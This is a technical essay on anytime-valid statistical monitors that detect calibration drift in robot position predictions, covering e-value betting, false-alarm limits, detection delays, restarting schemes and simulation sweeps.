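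Testing all the data collected so far makes false alarms less frequent but doesn't prevent them. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a calibrated predictor's count of misses will eventually differ from its expected value by more than any fixed number of standard errors. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022), Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues trace awareness of this problem to the 1940s, when the mathematician William Feller noticed it in research on extra-sensory perception. Statisticians later named it "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

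The limit on false alarms needs to cover the robot's whole period of operation. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a monitor as α-valid if its probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. A monitor that never raises an alarm meets this definition, so the aim is to find one that also responds quickly when the predictor is wrong.

### Building the monitor

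Valentin's monitor uses e-values, which Ramdas and colleagues explain in terms of betting. A sceptic bets against the robot's intervals, starting with one unit of money and staking everything they have before each outcome. The payoffs are set so that, if the intervals are calibrated, the expected payoff is at most one unit for each unit staked. A large fortune is therefore evidence against the intervals. The payoff per unit staked is an e-value, and the sceptic's fortune is the product of all the e-values so far.

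To set the payoffs, the developer chooses an alternative coverage that the monitor should be good at detecting. The illustrative choice here is 0.8, against a stated coverage of 0.9. Each factor is the probability of what happened under the alternative, divided by its probability under the stated coverage:

- a hit (an outcome inside the interval) multiplies the evidence by 0.8/0.9 = 0.889;
- a miss multiplies it by 0.2/0.1 = 2.

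The evidence starts at 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches 20. The table follows a robot that misses unusually often.

| Prediction | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | hit | 0.89 |
| 2 | hit | 0.79 |
| 3 | miss | 1.58 |
| 4 | hit | 1.40 |
| 5 | miss | 2.81 |
| 6 | miss | 5.62 |
| 7 | hit | 4.99 |
| 8 | miss | 9.99 |
| 9 | miss | 19.98 |
| 10 | hit | 17.76 |
| 11 | miss | 35.51 (alarm) |

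About six hits cancel one miss. Five misses in a row at the start would bring the evidence to 32 and trigger the alarm. Every miss counts the same, whether the outcome is 1 cm or 1 m outside the interval.

### Proof of the 5% limit

Let c be the probability that the next outcome falls inside its interval, given everything that has happened so far. The expected value of the next factor is

(0.8/0.9)c + 2(1 − c) = 2 − (10/9)c.

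The expected factor equals 1 when c is 0.9 and is less than 1 when c is higher. Intervals that are too wide therefore tend to lower the evidence, so the monitor is one-sided. When c is 0.78, as for the over-confident robot, the expected factor is 1.13.

If c is at least 0.9 at every step, the expected evidence after the next prediction is at most the current evidence. A process that has this property, starts at 1 and never becomes negative is called a test supermartingale, or a test martingale if the expected next value always equals the current one. Since the evidence starts at 1, its expected value at any later step is at most 1.

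The limit on false alarms follows from an inequality that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose that the monitor freezes the evidence as soon as it reaches 20. Freezing can't raise the expected value, so the expected frozen evidence after n predictions is still at most 1. Let q be the probability that the alarm has occurred by then. In those cases the frozen evidence is at least 20, and in all others it is at least 0, so its expected value is at least 20q. It follows that

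20q ≤ 1, and therefore q ≤ 1/20 = 5%.

This holds for every n, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. To lower this limit to 1%, the developer would set the threshold at 100.

The true probability of a false alarm is somewhat below 5% because the evidence usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. An alarm can occur only on a miss, which doubles the evidence. The evidence was below 20 before the miss, so it is always below 40 at an alarm. If coverage is exactly 90% at every step, the lifetime probability of a false alarm is therefore between 2.5% and 5%.

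The limit applies to one robot and one start of the monitor. In a fleet of 100 calibrated robots, the developer should expect up to five false alarms, and every restart after an alarm carries a new risk of up to 5%. The share of alarms that are false can also be higher than 5%. Suppose that one robot in ten eventually becomes over-confident and the monitor detects nine out of ten such cases. Among 1,000 robots there would be 90 genuine alarms and up to 45 false ones, so up to a third of the alarms could be false.

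The monitor can also include a tolerance. If it uses 0.86 in place of 0.9, a hit multiplies the evidence by 0.93 and a miss multiplies it by 1.43. The 5% limit on false alarms then applies to every robot whose coverage stays at or above 86%, but the evidence against a dangerous robot grows more slowly.

### Coverage at every step

The proof requires that at every step, given all the earlier hits and misses, the next outcome has at least a 90% chance of falling inside its interval. The predictions don't have to be independent. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, use a similar condition to define calibration over time. For one-step-ahead forecasts, each PIT value must be uniform given all the earlier ones.

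Average coverage of 90% is not enough to guarantee the 5% limit on false alarms. Suppose the robot's position error changes only after every fifth prediction, so that hits and misses come in groups of five. If one group in ten consists of misses, average coverage is exactly 90%. But a group of misses multiplies the evidence by 32, and if that group comes first, it triggers the alarm immediately. The probability that this robot ever triggers an alarm is about 40%.

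Clusters of misses can trigger an alarm that contradicts the average coverage but correctly indicates a danger. For example, the robot that is over-confident only near the edge has about 90% coverage on average, but if it stays near the edge for a long time, its misses cluster and the monitor is likely to raise an alarm.

Choe and Ramdas (2021) draw a related distinction in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, between two hypotheses about a pair of forecasters. The strong hypothesis is that the first forecaster is no better than the second at any step, and the weak one is that it is no better on average. If the first is slightly better every Sunday and much worse on all other days, a powerful test will reject the strong hypothesis, even though the second is better overall. Valentin's monitor tests a strong hypothesis, so an alarm is evidence that coverage was too low at some point, not that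 it was too low on average.

Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, proves that no predictor with intervals of finite width can guarantee the strong version without assumptions about how the world may change. The predictor must issue each interval before it sees the outcome, and a sudden change can move the outcome far outside the interval. Fang's method instead controls the average probability of a miss, either since the start or over a recent period. A developer whose safety argument needs only average coverage should choose a monitor designed for that.

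Overlapping forecasts violate the condition more predictably. If a car forecasts a pedestrian's position three seconds ahead and does so ten times a second, it issues 30 forecasts before it observes the first outcome. One unexpected turn can make many of them wrong together, even if the car used all the information it had. Arnold and colleagues show that multiplying the e-values is then invalid. They divide the forecasts into 30 interleaved series, average the evidence from these, and raise the threshold. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, give the higher threshold as e·ln(k)/α for forecasts k steps ahead, where e is 2.718. For the car, this raises the threshold from 20 to 185. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) describes a second remedy, which keeps the threshold but changes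 the e-values.

In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) show how badly such a guarantee can fail in practice. They used a different monitor, which tests whether a stream of error scores is exchangeable, meaning that the order of the scores carries no information. Ville's inequality limits false alarms for this type of monitor too. They ran it on five real datasets, including electricity use and road traffic, with a threshold of 20. If the scores had been exchangeable, at most about 7 of the 135 runs should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did.

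Some of those alarms could have been genuine, since real data do change. Han and Qu therefore ran the whole system on artificial data without drift, and all 60 runs still raised an alarm. When they fed the monitor independent random scores instead, at most 1 run in 60 did, so the monitor itself was not the cause. The scores in the full system came from a forecaster that kept adjusting itself, and consecutive 96-step forecasts shared 95 time steps. A developer who cites the 5% limit should also test the complete system on data without drift.

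### A year of weather forecasts

Valentin applies several of these checks to one set of forecasts, and the results appear to conflict. For each day of 2016, a simple statistical model predicted the next day's highest temperature at a weather station by fitting a normal distribution to the previous 30 days.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Two-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the PIT values | Rejects (p = 0.001) |
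| One-sided test on the folded values, 2-point tolerance | Passes |
| Coverage at 18 levels with Bonferroni correction, no tolerance | Rejects |
| The same coverage test, 2-point tolerance | Passes |
| Runtime monitor at the 90% level | Reaches 20 at around day 100 to 150, then falls back |

The two-sided test detects any departure from the stated distribution. Here the PIT values lean to one side, which Valentin attributes to a small bias in the forecasts. The one-sided test checks only whether the intervals were too narrow over the whole year. The forecasts pass it even without the tolerance, but the test isn't strict. With 365 forecasts, it allows a shortfall of 6.4 percentage points for chance and 2 more for tolerance. It could therefore pass 90% intervals that contained only 82% of outcomes, which is below the 86% that the robot's safety argument requires.

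A run of misses in the spring triggered the monitor's alarm. The later decline in the monitor's evidence doesn't cancel the alarm, because the 5% limit applies to the first time the evidence reaches 20. A test on the whole year can easily fail to detect such a period. Arnold and colleagues describe a forecaster whose bias changes direction halfway through the year, so the full year's PIT values look almost uniform.

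All these results can therefore be correct. The forecasts had a small bias, and their intervals were wide enough over the year to pass a lenient test but may have been too narrow for some weeks. The spring alarm could also be one of the false alarms that the 5% limit allows, or the result of clustered misses, and the monitor's trace alone isn't enough to tell which. Because the same data can give such different results, a developer has to choose the test and the tolerance before seeing the outcomes. Otherwise the developer could cite whichever check passed in the safety case.

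### Does the one-sided test ignore bias?

Valentin describes the one-sided folded test as "effectively blind to bias" and considers this desirable, because a safety engineer cares about the width of the intervals. This is true only when the bias is small. If a forecast's stated standard deviation is right but its mean is wrong by b standard deviations, the coverage of its 90% intervals is

Φ(1.645 − b) − Φ(−1.645 − b).

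The table also gives the largest shortfall at any level and the number of comparisons at which the test's 5% limit falls to that size.

| Bias, in standard deviations | Coverage of 90% intervals | Largest shortfall at any level | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 89% | 1 point | about 16,000 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 6 points | about 440 |
| 1 | 74% | 21 points | about 35 |

When the bias is small, the extra misses on one side of the interval are almost balanced by fewer misses on the other, so the loss of coverage grows roughly with the square of the bias. With 365 forecasts, the test has little chance of detecting a bias of 0.2 standard deviations but will almost always detect a bias of 1.

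If the robot overestimates its distance from the edge by 0.15 m, a moderate bias of half its stated standard deviation, the risk per approach rises from the claimed 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 95,000. If it underestimates the distance by the same amount, the risk falls below the claimed figure. Its 90% intervals contain 86% of outcomes in both cases, so neither the folded test nor the coverage monitor can distinguish them.

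The developer can tell the two apart by counting only the dangerous misses, in which the robot is closer to the edge than the lower end of its interval. A calibrated robot has a dangerous miss in 5% of its predictions, the robot that overestimates its distance in about 13%, and the one that underestimates it in fewer than 2%. The same type of monitor can track these misses, with a stated coverage of 0.95 and an alternative coverage below 0.95.

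## Mathematical analysis: how soon over-confidence is detected and when it is missed

The 5% limit applies only to calibrated robots, so a monitor can satisfy it and still miss most over-confidence. Suppose the developer had set the alternative coverage to 0.3 instead of 0.8. A hit would multiply the evidence by 0.33 and a miss would multiply it by 7. At 90% coverage the expected factor is still 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 7 = 1, so the proof still holds. But for a robot whose real standard deviation has grown from 0.3 m to 0.4 m, hits lower the evidence much faster than misses raise it. In more than 70% of cases, this monitor would never raise an alarm.

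The developer therefore needs a separate calculation for detection, which requires an assumption about how outcomes behave once the intervals are too narrow. The simplest assumption is that outcomes are independent and each falls inside its interval with the same probability q, the true coverage.

### Growth of the evidence and the average delay

With the alternative at 0.8, each hit multiplies the evidence by 0.889 and each miss doubles it. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so the log evidence grows on average by

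g(q) = q ln(0.8/0.9) + (1 − q) ln 2 ≈ 0.693 − 0.811q

per prediction. To reach the alarm threshold of 20, the log evidence has to climb from 0 to ln 20, or about 3.0. The average delay is therefore roughly ln 20 / g(q).

| Real standard deviation (0.3 m stated) | Ratio of real to stated | Coverage of 90% intervals | Growth per prediction | Average delay, in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 m | 1.1 | 86.5% | −0.008 | no reliable alarm |
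| 0.36 m | 1.2 | 83% | 0.020 | 146 |
| 0.4 m | 1.33 | 78% | 0.058 | 51 |
| 0.45 m | 1.5 | 73% | 0.103 | 29 |
| 0.6 m | 2 | 59% | 0.215 | 14 |

The true averages are up to 23% longer because the miss that triggers the alarm raises the evidence past 20, to a value below 40.

In the first row, at 86.5% coverage, the evidence shrinks for a typical robot, even though the expected factor is 1.04 and the expected evidence therefore grows. A few robots with unusually many misses account for nearly all of that growth. The delay therefore depends on the average logarithm of the factor, not on the average factor.

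The timing claim in the example argument depends on the spread of the delay as well as its average. During the first 60 or so predictions, the alarm rule amounts to a count: 5 misses in the first 8 predictions, 6 in the first 15, 7 in the first 22, and one more for every further seven predictions. The argument allowed 500 approaches for detecting a drift to 0.4 m. If every approach gives a comparison, the monitor almost always raises the alarm in time. If the robot passes a marker only on every tenth approach, the monitor has 50 comparisons and raises the alarm in time in only 59% of cases. The probability m that a faultless monitor is too late, which dominated the modified reliability bound, is then 0.41.

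For a drift to 0.6 m, the allowance was about 10 approaches. Even with a comparison on every approach, the monitor has only a 23% chance of raising the alarm within that allowance. The developer therefore needs some other protection against large, sudden drifts.

### The blind range

The growth is zero at a coverage of 0.693/0.811, or 85.5%. Between 85.5% and 90%, the robot is over-confident but the evidence tends to fall. Alarms can still happen by chance. At 86.5% coverage, about half of all robots would eventually trigger one, almost always early on.

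The blind range is mostly harmless for this robot because its safety argument holds for coverage down to 86%. Only coverage between 85.5% and 86% is too low for the argument yet would be missed by the monitor. A developer whose argument requires higher coverage could move the alternative closer to 0.9, which narrows the blind range but slows the response to large drifts.

| Alternative coverage | Blind range | Delay at ratio 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2 |
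|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 87.6% to 90% | 574 | 138 | 69 | 43 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 85.5% to 90% | none reliable | 146 | 51 | 29 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 81.4% to 90% | none reliable | none reliable | 71 | 26 | 10 |

Growth is fastest when the alternative equals the true coverage, but even then detection takes about 490 predictions at a ratio of 1.1. If coverage is 89% instead of 90%, detection takes about 5,500. The delay is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the shortfall, so no choice of alternative makes small shortfalls quick to detect.

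The developer can combine several alternatives by averaging their products, as *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) does in its framework for detecting changes in a stream of data. A monitor that averages all three products in the table raises an alarm by the time one of them reaches 60. Its average delay is about 14 for a ratio of 2 and about 790 for a ratio of 1.1, so a single monitor covers both ends of the table. Using the largest product instead of the average would raise alarms sooner, but would in general break the limit on false alarms.

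### How healthy operation weakens the monitor

All these delays apply to a robot that is over-confident from the first prediction. Calibration drift begins later, after the monitor has collected evidence in the robot's favour. At exactly 90% coverage, the log evidence falls by 0.037 per prediction, so after 1,000 healthy predictions it is about −37, which corresponds to evidence of about 10⁻¹⁶.

If coverage then drops to 80%, the log evidence rises by 0.044 per prediction but must first regain what it lost. The alarm therefore takes about 890 predictions, compared with 67 if coverage had dropped at the start. For a drift to 0.4 m, the delay grows from 51 to about 680, which exceeds the allowance of 500 approaches. The average delay already exceeds the allowance after about 700 healthy comparisons.

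The monitor has a serious flaw for deployed systems, because it steadily loses its ability to detect a change during healthy operation. Valentin proposes it to detect calibration drift in deployment, but the published method multiplies the evidence from the first prediction onward and never restarts. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, however long healthy operation lasts.

### Restarting the evidence

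Shin and colleagues describe two ways to restart. In the first, called CUSUM, the monitor resets the evidence to 1 whenever it has fallen below 1, and then applies the next factor. In the second, named after Shiryaev and Roberts, the monitor adds 1 to the evidence before applying each factor. The evidence is then a sum of running products, one started at every prediction, so one of them always starts close to the change. Shin and colleagues prove that the delay no longer depends on how long the system was healthy. Even after the least favourable history, the average delay stays within the bound for a monitor that starts at the change.

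Restarting replaces the 5% lifetime limit with a weaker guarantee. If the robot is calibrated, each running product has an expected value of at most 1, so their sum after n predictions has an expected value of at most n. At an alarm the sum has reached the threshold, so the average number of predictions before a false alarm is at least as large as the threshold. A threshold of 20 guarantees an average of only 20 predictions. This bound is pessimistic for CUSUM, whose true average for a robot with exactly 90% coverage is several hundred predictions. But a restarted monitor will eventually raise a false alarm on a calibrated robot, whatever its threshold.

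The developer can keep a limit on the probability of a false alarm by giving each start time a weight, with weights that add up to at most 1. The example argument covers 10,000 approaches, so one choice is a weight of 1/10,000 for each of 10,000 start times. A product that starts at the change must then reach 200,000 instead of 20. If operation has no fixed end, the weights have to shrink. Farran gives the start at prediction τ a weight of 1/(τ(τ + 1)) in PITMonitor, which watches for changes in the distribution of PIT values. These weights sum to exactly 1, and the monitor can update the whole average with one addition and one multiplication per prediction:

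new evidence = next factor × (old evidence + next weight).

The same weights work for the coverage monitor. A product that starts at prediction 1,001 must reach 1,001 × 1,002 × 20, or about 20 million.

| Monitor, after 1,000 healthy predictions | Factor by which evidence must grow | Delay, drop to 80% coverage | Delay, drift to 0.4 m | Guarantee on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single product, never restarted | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 894 | 679 | at most 5%, ever |
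| CUSUM, threshold 20 | 20 | 67 | 51 | at least 20 predictions on average |
| CUSUM, threshold 1,000 | 1,000 | 156 | 118 | at least 1,000 predictions on average |
| Equal weights on 10,000 start times | 200,000 | 275 | 209 | at most 5% in 10,000 predictions |
| Weights 1/(τ(τ + 1)) | 20 million | 379 | 288 | at most 5%, ever |

The last two delays are somewhat pessimistic, because products that started shortly before the change also contribute to the total. With the shrinking weights, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the length of healthy operation. After 10,000 healthy predictions, a drop to 80% coverage would take about 480 predictions to detect instead of 379.

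If every approach gives a comparison, every restarted or weighted version in the table meets the allowance of 500 approaches on average. If only every tenth approach has a marker, none does, because 500 approaches give only 50 comparisons and even the version with the weakest guarantee needs 51. Measuring the true position more often would therefore help this safety case more than a better statistic. Where frequent measurements are available, the choice of version depends on the consequences of a false alarm. CUSUM with a threshold of 1,000 is reasonable for the warehouse robot, but there is more reason to keep the 5% limit and accept the longer delay for a car that stops on the motorway after an alarm.

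### What averages hide

The growth formula depends on coverage averaged over all the predictions the monitor receives. If a robot is calibrated on the open floor but has 78% coverage near the edge, the average growth stays negative until predictions near the edge make up about 39% of the total. If they make up 5%, average coverage is 89.4%, well inside the blind range, even though the intervals on the open floor are not too wide. If those intervals were too wide, they could cancel the shortfall in average coverage entirely, as in the earlier example of the well-lit floor.

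*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) examines this cancellation in forecasts, where coverage can be too low for some predicted values or forecast horizons and too high for others. It measures the miscoverage that cancellation hides as a gap, but the estimated gap is positive even without cancellation, because chance alone makes coverage uneven. To test for real cancellation across predicted values, it shuffles the complete records of hits and misses among the series and recomputes the gap. The tests have little power on small datasets, so a developer with few comparisons cannot treat a large raw gap as evidence of cancellation, or a negative test result as evidence that there is none.

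Brief failures are also easy to miss. When its evidence is at or below 1, the CUSUM monitor with a threshold of 1,000 needs at least ten misses in a row to raise an alarm. After 1,000 healthy predictions, the single product that never restarts needs about 58 in a row. If a robot crosses a wet patch in five predictions, neither monitor can raise an alarm from these starting points, but the robot could slide over the edge in that time.

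Such failures do leave clusters of misses, which a test can look for directly. The Christoffersen test, from finance, jointly checks the number of misses and whether one miss makes the next more likely. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) simulated its power over 572 steps with moderately clustered misses. When misses should occur 5% of the time, the test detected the problem in 83.9% of simulations. The outer intervals again provide the least evidence. When misses should occur 1% of the time, the test detected the same degree of clustering in only 42.6% of simulations, because there were about 6 misses instead of 29.

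Averaging over directions can also hide over-confidence when predictions have many dimensions. Valentin's monitor for a robot moving in a plane picks a random direction at each step and checks whether the true position falls inside the interval along that direction. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, twice as large as stated in one direction and as large as stated in every direction perpendicular to it. In two dimensions, the average coverage is about 72% and the delay is 28 predictions. In six dimensions, enough to describe the position and orientation of a rigid object, the coverage is 83% and the delay is about 140 predictions. In ten dimensions, the coverage is 85.5%, which is the edge of the blind range.

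Valentin warns that errors confined to a few directions become easier to miss as dimensions are added, and recommends testing more directions, for example 30 to 60 for a six-dimensional pose. If the developer keeps separate evidence for 60 fixed directions and averages it, the evidence for the direction that lines up with the error must reach 1,200 instead of 20. This delays detection far less than diluting the error across all directions. An engineer who already suspects one direction, such as the one in which worn tyres slip, can test that one alone.

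### Calibration in each situation

Ideally the developer would show that coverage is 90% in every situation, whatever the robot's position, speed and lighting, which statisticians call conditional coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a text on prediction intervals with guaranteed average coverage, contains a theorem on why no method can guarantee this without assumptions. If a method guaranteed 90% conditional coverage for every possible data distribution, then wherever situations vary continuously, its prediction would have to include any given value, however implausible, with a probability of at least 90%, so the robot would have to report that the edge might be almost anywhere.

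Testing for conditional coverage has the same difficulty. Suppose the floor consists of strips so thin that no two comparisons fall in the same one. Half the strips have 100% coverage and half have 80%, in an order the developer doesn't know. Each comparison then has a 90% chance of being a hit, just as it would for a robot with 90% coverage everywhere, so no test can distinguish the two robots.

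*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on detecting miscalibration in classifiers, which assign probabilities to categories. If a classifier is calibrated, events it gives a 70% probability, for example, happen 70% of the time. If the calibration error can vary arbitrarily fast with the predicted probability, any test with a 5% false-rejection rate misses some substantial errors at least 95% of the time, however large the sample, so it detects those errors no better than rejecting at random would.

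Detection becomes possible if the error changes smoothly, but it needs a lot of data. If there is a fixed limit on how steeply the error can change, their formula implies that halving the smallest detectable error takes about 5.7 times as much data for two categories and about 90 times as much for ten. For a robot, the smoothness assumption might be that coverage changes little over half a metre of floor. The developer has to justify this assumption from knowledge of the sensors, because the data can't establish it. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) also notes that methods that achieve conditional coverage rely on smoothness and growing sample sizes.

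### What binning can recover

Testing groups of predictions, or bins, separately is a practical substitute. Valentin suggests three, five or ten bins and points out that the tests are independent because each prediction belongs to only one bin. However, each bin has a smaller sample. Dividing a 5% false-rejection rate among ten bins of 100 comparisons raises the number of misses at which a bin fails the one-sided test from 16 to 19. This lowers the chance of detecting a bin whose real standard deviation is 0.4 m from 94% to about 78%. If only one prediction in twenty comes from near the edge, collecting 100 comparisons there takes 2,000 predictions.

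Binned tests can also miss errors that cancel out within a bin. In simulations by Lee, Huang and their co-authors, tests with fixed bins missed errors that alternated in sign within a bin, even with 10,000 samples. Their own test detected these errors by using narrower bins as the number of samples grew.

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, avoid fixed bins by training a classifier to predict from the situation whether each outcome will be a hit or a miss. If coverage is 90% everywhere, no classifier can do better than always predicting a 90% chance of a hit. If one does better on data it wasn't trained on, coverage must vary. Its advantage gives an estimated lower bound on the average deviation from 90%. They can split this estimate into a part from intervals that are too narrow and a part from intervals that are too wide.

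They compared the approach with binning on artificial data in which coverage depended on one of eight features and deviated from 90% by 9.8 percentage points on average. With 1,500 test points, a standard measure based on automatically chosen groups gave a deviation of 1.6 points, barely more than the 1.4 it gave for a predictor with perfect conditional coverage. The classifier's estimates for the same two predictors were 9.1 and −0.5 points. Another common method, which searches for the worst slice of the data, indicated poor coverage for both predictors, a false alarm for the perfect one.

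The contrast partly results from how the groups were formed. An algorithm clustered the points using all eight features, seven of which were irrelevant. An engineer who knows that the edge matters could group the points by distance from it and would probably do much better. The classifier is most useful when nobody knows which feature matters, but a poor result shows only that this classifier found no pattern. The classifier also assumes independent test data, so by itself it is an offline check.

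Its idea also applies to the runtime monitor, however. The false-alarm limit still holds if the alternative coverage differs between predictions, as long as the monitor fixes it before seeing each outcome, so the alternative can depend on the situation. The developer might set it to 0.78 near the edge. On the open floor it can equal the stated coverage of 0.9, which makes every factor 1 and leaves the evidence unchanged. Such a monitor detects a drift to 0.4 m after about 50 comparisons near the edge, however many predictions the robot makes elsewhere. It still loses sensitivity during healthy operation near the edge, so it also needs restarts or start-time weights.

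Shin and colleagues also allow the alternative to come from an estimate based on past outcomes, so a classifier retrained during operation could supply it. Neither a classifier nor a set of bins can separate situations by a condition the robot doesn't record. If coverage falls only on wet floors and no sensor detects water, predictions for wet and dry floors end up in the same average.

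## Simulation sweeps: how the monitor responds as mismatch grows

The delays in the previous section assume that outcomes are independent and that the developer knows the true coverage. In a real position filter, however, errors carry over from one step to the next, and worn tyres affect coverage only indirectly, by changing how the robot moves. To find out how a monitor responds to such a filter, a developer can run a sensitivity sweep in simulation, setting the mismatch between the filter's model and the simulated world to several sizes and recording how often and how soon the monitor raises an alarm at each.

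### A robot that drifts

Valentin ran a small sweep of this type. A simulated robot moves randomly across a plane, with a small steady drift, and takes noisy measurements of its distance to beacons at known positions. A particle filter estimates the robot's position using 500 guesses, called particles. It moves each one according to a model of the robot's motion and gives more weight to those that agree with the measurements. The model leaves out the drift, so the particles lag slightly behind the robot.

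A cloud in two dimensions has no single 90% interval, so the monitor reduces it to one dimension at every step:

1. It draws a new direction at random, independently of the robot's true position.
2. It projects the particles and the true position onto a line in that direction.
3. It forms the central 90% interval of the projected particles, taking their weights into account.
4. It records a hit or a miss and multiplies the evidence by the corresponding factor, as the coverage monitor does.

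The alarm threshold is 20. If the filter is calibrated, the true position has a 90% chance of falling inside the interval whichever direction comes up, so the 5% limit on false alarms still applies. The developer also doesn't have to guess which direction the filter will be wrong in.

Valentin set the drift to 0.5, 1 and 2 times a baseline value and simulated 20 runs of 500 steps at each setting. The third column of the table, which is not in the paper, gives exact binomial intervals calculated from the counts.

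| Drift | Runs with an alarm | 95% interval for the alarm probability | Median step of the first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × baseline | 0 of 20 | 0–17% | none |
| Baseline | 3 of 20 | 3–38% | about 330 |
| 2 × baseline | 9 of 20 | 23–68% | about 143 |

Valentin infers from these results that the monitor's response "scales predictably with the magnitude of model mismatch", and suggests that a certifier would cite the sweep as evidence of the monitor's sensitivity.

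### What 60 runs can establish

The sweep shows that alarms are more common at double drift than at half drift. If the size of the drift made no difference, chance would produce a split as uneven as 0 and 9 only about once in 800 such experiments. The sweep also shows that the monitor can react to an error whose direction nobody specified in advance. But the comparisons between neighbouring settings are weak, because chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 3 and 9 about 8% of the time, and one as uneven as 0 and 3 about 23% of the time. The sweep therefore gives little information about the shape of the rise between half and double drift.

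At the largest drift, 11 of the 20 runs ended without an alarm. A safety case that relies on the monitor detecting this drift within 500 steps could use a detection probability of at most 23%, the lower end of the interval.

Such a wide interval also limits what the developer can learn from a fleet later on. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, estimate how often conditions have changed from how often a detector raises an alarm. If a share p of cases has changed, then

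alarm rate = hit rate × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p),

which the developer can solve for p. Suppose that 10% of a robot fleet raises an alarm and that the false-alarm rate is 5%. With a hit rate of 68%, about 8% of the robots are drifting. With a hit rate of 23%, about 28% are. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues varied how often a change occurred, not how large it was, so their method takes the hit rate as given. A sweep has to supply it.

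Valentin's sweep has no runs without drift, so it doesn't test whether the complete system stays within the 5% limit on false alarms. Han and Qu's system exceeded that limit. Valentin treats the absence of alarms at half drift as a match for the expected false-alarm rate, but 0 alarms in 20 runs is compatible with any rate up to 17%. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise 3 or more alarms in 20 runs about 8% of the time, so the baseline drift may have had hardly any effect on the number of alarms.

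The median alarm times cover only the runs that raised an alarm. Only three runs did at baseline, so the median of 330 is the alarm time of a single run. Over all 20 runs, the median is above 500 steps at both baseline and double drift. Counts over all the runs are more informative, with 5 of 20 raising an alarm by about step 143 at double drift and 2 of 20 by about step 330 at baseline.

Leaving out runs in which the monitor raises no alarm can greatly change a conclusion. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested monitors for classifiers that screen text for harmful content. Among streams in which the monitor raised an alarm, the pairing of classifier and type of change explained 19% of the variation in detection delay. When Leong also accounted for the streams without an alarm, that share fell to 2 or 3%.

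Three features of the set-up also make the monitor's task easier than in real operation. The drift was present from the first step, so the monitor never had to recover from evidence it had accumulated while the filter was healthy. The only mismatch was a steady drift. The simulator supplied the robot's true position at every step, which gave the monitor 500 comparisons per run.

### How over-confident did the filter become?

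Valentin gives the drift only as a multiple of the baseline, but a planner's risk depends on how far the real errors exceed the stated ones. An appendix offers some evidence on this from one trajectory, where the particles' 50% intervals contained 49% of true positions and those of a normal distribution fitted to the particles contained 46%. Both are within chance variation of 50%.

The alarm counts allow a rough estimate of the intervals' actual coverage. If the alternative coverage was 0.8 and misses were independent, the monitor would raise an alarm within 500 steps in 45% of runs when the 90% intervals covered about 86% of outcomes, and in 15% of runs when they covered about 88%. The robot near the edge can tolerate coverage down to 86%, so by that standard even double drift may have been harmless, and the 11 silent runs would not count as failures. If the same drift was dangerous for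 the system in question, the monitor missed more than half of the dangerous runs. The alarm counts are not enough to tell which case applies.

The theory also predicts how coverage loss grows with drift. A steady lag acts like a bias, and the coverage lost to a small bias grows with the square of that bias. If the lag is proportional to the drift, doubling the drift should therefore quadruple the coverage loss. The table assumes that the baseline drift lowers coverage by 1 percentage point.

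| Drift | Coverage of 90% intervals | Expected share of 500-step runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 4% |
| 0.5 × baseline | 89.75% | 5% |
| Baseline | 89% | 8% |
| 2 × baseline | 86% | about half |
| 4 × baseline | 75% | almost all |

Valentin's counts are compatible with this curve, but nobody could have derived the curve from the baseline runs. If the true alarm rate at baseline were the observed 3 in 20, the shortfall there would be 2 points. That would imply a shortfall of 8 points at double drift and an alarm in about 98% of runs, more than twice the 45% that occurred. With so few runs, the alarm rate at one drift level poorly predicts the rate at the next.

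By the same calculation, the coverage shortfall along the drift itself is about twice the average over all directions, so using random directions makes the monitor less sensitive. At double drift, coverage in the drift direction would be 82% instead of 86%, and a monitor that always used that direction would raise an alarm in nearly every run instead of half of them. Valentin notes that such a monitor would respond earlier, but the developer would have to know the direction beforehand.

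### Sweeps of other monitors

*Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Cline, Macaranas and Farzan, 2026) sweeps more settings for a related monitor, using a simulated team of four robots. A filter predicts each robot's progress on its task, and the monitor divides the squared prediction error by the filter's predicted variance. This ratio averages about 1 if the filter is calibrated and more if it is over-confident. The monitor averages the ratio over 15 steps and raises an alarm if the average stays too high.

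The filter assumes a sensor noise of 0.007, and Cline and colleagues increased the real noise step by step. They call the resulting percentages "accuracy", but the values are close to zero when there is no fault, so they must be the share of runs with an alarm.

| Real noise, relative to the assumed noise | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 7% |
| 1.11 | 23% |
| 1.23 | 37% |
| 1.34 | 47% |
| 1.40 | 80% |
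| 1.46 | 93% |
| 1.57 | 100% |

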